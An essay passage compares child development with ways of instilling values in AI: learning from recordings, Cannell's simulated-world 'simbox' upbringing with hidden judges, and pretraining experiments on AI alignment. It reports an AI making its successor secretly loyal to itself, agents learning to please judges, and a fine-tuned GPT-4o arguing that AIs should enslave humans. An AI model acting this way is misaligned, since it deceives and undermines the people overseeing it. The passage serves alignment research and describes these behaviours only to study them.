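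But very young children learn little from recordings. In 2003 Patricia Kuhl and colleagues reported that nine-month-old American babies who played with Mandarin speakers over 12 sessions learned to tell apart two Mandarin sounds. Babies who watched recordings of the same speakers showed no measurable learning. Sarah Roseberry and colleagues (2014) found that two-year-olds learned new verbs about as well from a live video call as from someone in the room, but did not learn them from a recording of a call with another child. The important difference was apparently whether the person on the screen responded to them.

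In 1981 Jacqueline Sachs and colleagues described a hearing boy called Jim whose deaf parents didn't sign to him much. He heard English mainly on television. At almost four he spoke in oddly built sentences, but he improved quickly once adults began talking with him regularly.

These studies are about language, and recordings may teach behavior better than they teach language. In 1963 Albert Bandura and colleagues showed nursery school children a film of an adult beating up an inflatable doll. The children later copied the attack about as much as children who had watched it in person. Carruthers's example of children who took on attitudes to made-up groups just from hearing about them also suggests that people can learn some of the content of their values without much interaction.

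Language models learned grammar from text that never responded to them, which no baby could do, so babies' difficulty with recordings doesn't apply directly to an AI. The stronger reason for live contact is that Approval Reward depends on people who react to the AI. Byrnes accepts that some interaction is necessary, but he thinks it could be a small part of the whole. Videos without good sound or subtitles might also leave an AI slow to understand other minds, like deaf children whose parents don't sign fluently.

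### Growing up in a simulated world

Cannell would raise the AI among other artificial agents in a simulated world, which he calls a simbox. Like Byrnes, he wants to imitate the way in which evolution gave people concern for others, but he expects the innate part to be simpler. His agents would develop in four steps:

1. An agent starts out selfish. It is curious and seeks "empowerment", which roughly means keeping as many options open as possible.
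2. To get what it wants, it has to predict other agents, so it learns what they want.
3. A crude built-in detector finds the part of the network that has learned to represent other agents' goals. This has to happen during a critical window, and it can go wrong if early experience is too unusual, as when a gosling imprints on a person.
4. The agent's own motivation gradually shifts to what others want, or to giving them more options. By the end of its development it should be altruistic.

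Designers could also take the circuit in step 3 from an earlier agent and use it as the detector in the next one, which was not possible in evolution.

The simplest simbox could be a text adventure run by a language model. More advanced ones would be fantasy worlds with magic instead of technology, so that the agents had no concept of a computer and couldn't suspect that they were inside one. Human judges would score how the agents treated each other but never show them the scores, so the agents couldn't learn to please the judges. Kochanska similarly left children alone with forbidden toys, so that they wouldn't obey just to please an adult who was watching.

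In the final, more extreme test, an agent that had conquered its world would have to choose between giving up its own life to bring all the others back and ruling alone forever. Cannell worries that some agents might invent a religion. An agent that expected a god to reward it after death would have a selfish reason to behave well, so Cannell would try to design worlds where such beliefs don't arise.

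In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, Byrnes calls simbox testing an excellent idea but would use it only as an extra layer of protection. His main objection is that the simulated world has to differ from the real one, so training that produces a kind agent in the simulation might produce a dangerous one in the real world. For example, learning what a computer is could change how an agent thinks about everything else. Cannell replies in the same post that people born in 2000 are about as well aligned as people born in the year 0, despite the new technology.

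The reply shows only that human drives are robust. People in the Roman Empire had the same drives as we do but very different values. They loved their children as we do, but many also owned slaves and enjoyed watching men kill each other. An agent might likewise come out of a simbox with real concern for others but very different ideas about whose welfare matters.

*Blog post review* (2022) considers the plan promising but expects it to need too much computing power. A simulated village might be enough to expose a psychopath, but showing how an agent treats outsiders would take a much larger population. This matters because an agent might cooperate more with its own community than with outsiders, as the kibbutz members did in Ruffle and Sosis's experiment. The review adds that evolution had perhaps half a billion years to find the genetic nudges behind altruism. Finding them by trial and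 error could take a huge number of simulated worlds.

A comment under the review raises the more basic problem that the test is useful only if the AI's companions are humanlike, and nobody knows how to make them so. Cannell accepts that some humans may have to take part at first. Language models help because they can now play human characters fairly convincingly, but an AI raised by them would learn about people secondhand. The agents could also raise each other, as the orphans at Terezín partly did, but those children already had human drives.

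Simboxes also raise an ethical objection. Cannell describes them as harsh places in which agents compete to survive, and he would run many of them. If brain-like AGI is conscious, as Byrnes expects, a simbox might be as cruel as Harlow's isolation chambers, and it would be worse the more closely the agents resembled us.

### Is a language model's training an upbringing?

Companies already produce AI systems that express values, without copying any drives. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. In post-training, developers show it examples of good answers and reward it for answers that people or other models prefer. The model therefore has both of Turing's channels, with reward as one and text as the unemotional one.

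This training supplies the content of values, since a model reads more about honesty and fairness than any person could. But nothing in the training corresponds to Sympathy Reward, so a model that writes kindly might not stay kind in situations where its training hadn't favoured kindness.

Babies are cared for before they learn their culture, whereas a language model takes in the whole culture before anyone corrects it. In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) compares post-training to civilizing an adult raised by wolves, but thinks post-training is harder because the model already knows so much. He expects it to produce only superficial good manners. He would instead teach an AI values in stages from the start, each suited to what it could understand, as parents teach a toddler not to throw tantrums long before they discuss justice.

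The comparison with wolves is misleading in one way, because a pretrained model has absorbed little except human culture, which Victor of Aveyron had missed. The model is more like someone who has read every book in a library, including the worst ones, but has never met anybody. Still, researchers can test Minai's practical claim that values taught early go deeper.

### Whether early reading lasts

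Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four versions of a fairly small language model on different texts about AI. For two of the versions, about 1% of the text was invented documents, such as news articles and stories, in which AIs behaved well or badly. The researchers gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions. In one situation, an AI designing its successor could make the successor follow the developers' specification or make it secretly loyal to the AI itself. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action before any post-training.

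| Pretraining text | Situations covered by the invented documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones. The difference also remained after identical post-training. When the models were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text.

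These results show that text seen early in training can affect a model's later answers, but not that earlier is better. Adding the good documents only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit. The model trained on text about badly behaved AIs also ended up better after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text. Kenneth Li and colleagues similarly found in 2025 that a model with more toxic text in its pretraining was easier to steer away from toxicity afterwards. Choosing between two written options is also a weak test of a model's conduct, as a questionnaire is of a teenager's.

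In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) began giving three models safety material at different points in pretraining. One received it from the start, one after 20% of pretraining and one after 60%. The material included harmful passages rewritten to explain the danger, and examples of refusing harmful requests. A fourth model was trained only on harmless text throughout.

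With ordinary ways of generating text, the models that began after 20% or 60% of pretraining were the safest when it ended. The model that had read only harmless text was the least safe, perhaps because it had never learned what makes a request harmful. With a method that discards continuations the model itself flags as harmful, starting at the beginning worked best. It also made safe and harmful text easier to tell apart inside the network.

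As in the orphanage studies, the effects of timing and amount are hard to separate, because models that started earlier also received more safety material. But the larger amount can't explain why models that started later sometimes did better. Neither experiment found anything like the critical period for vision in kittens.

Later training can also undo much of a model's good behaviour. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an already post-trained OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. It then gave malicious answers to about a fifth of a selected set of unrelated questions, and sometimes argued that AIs should enslave humans. A language model has no innate sympathy to counteract such training.
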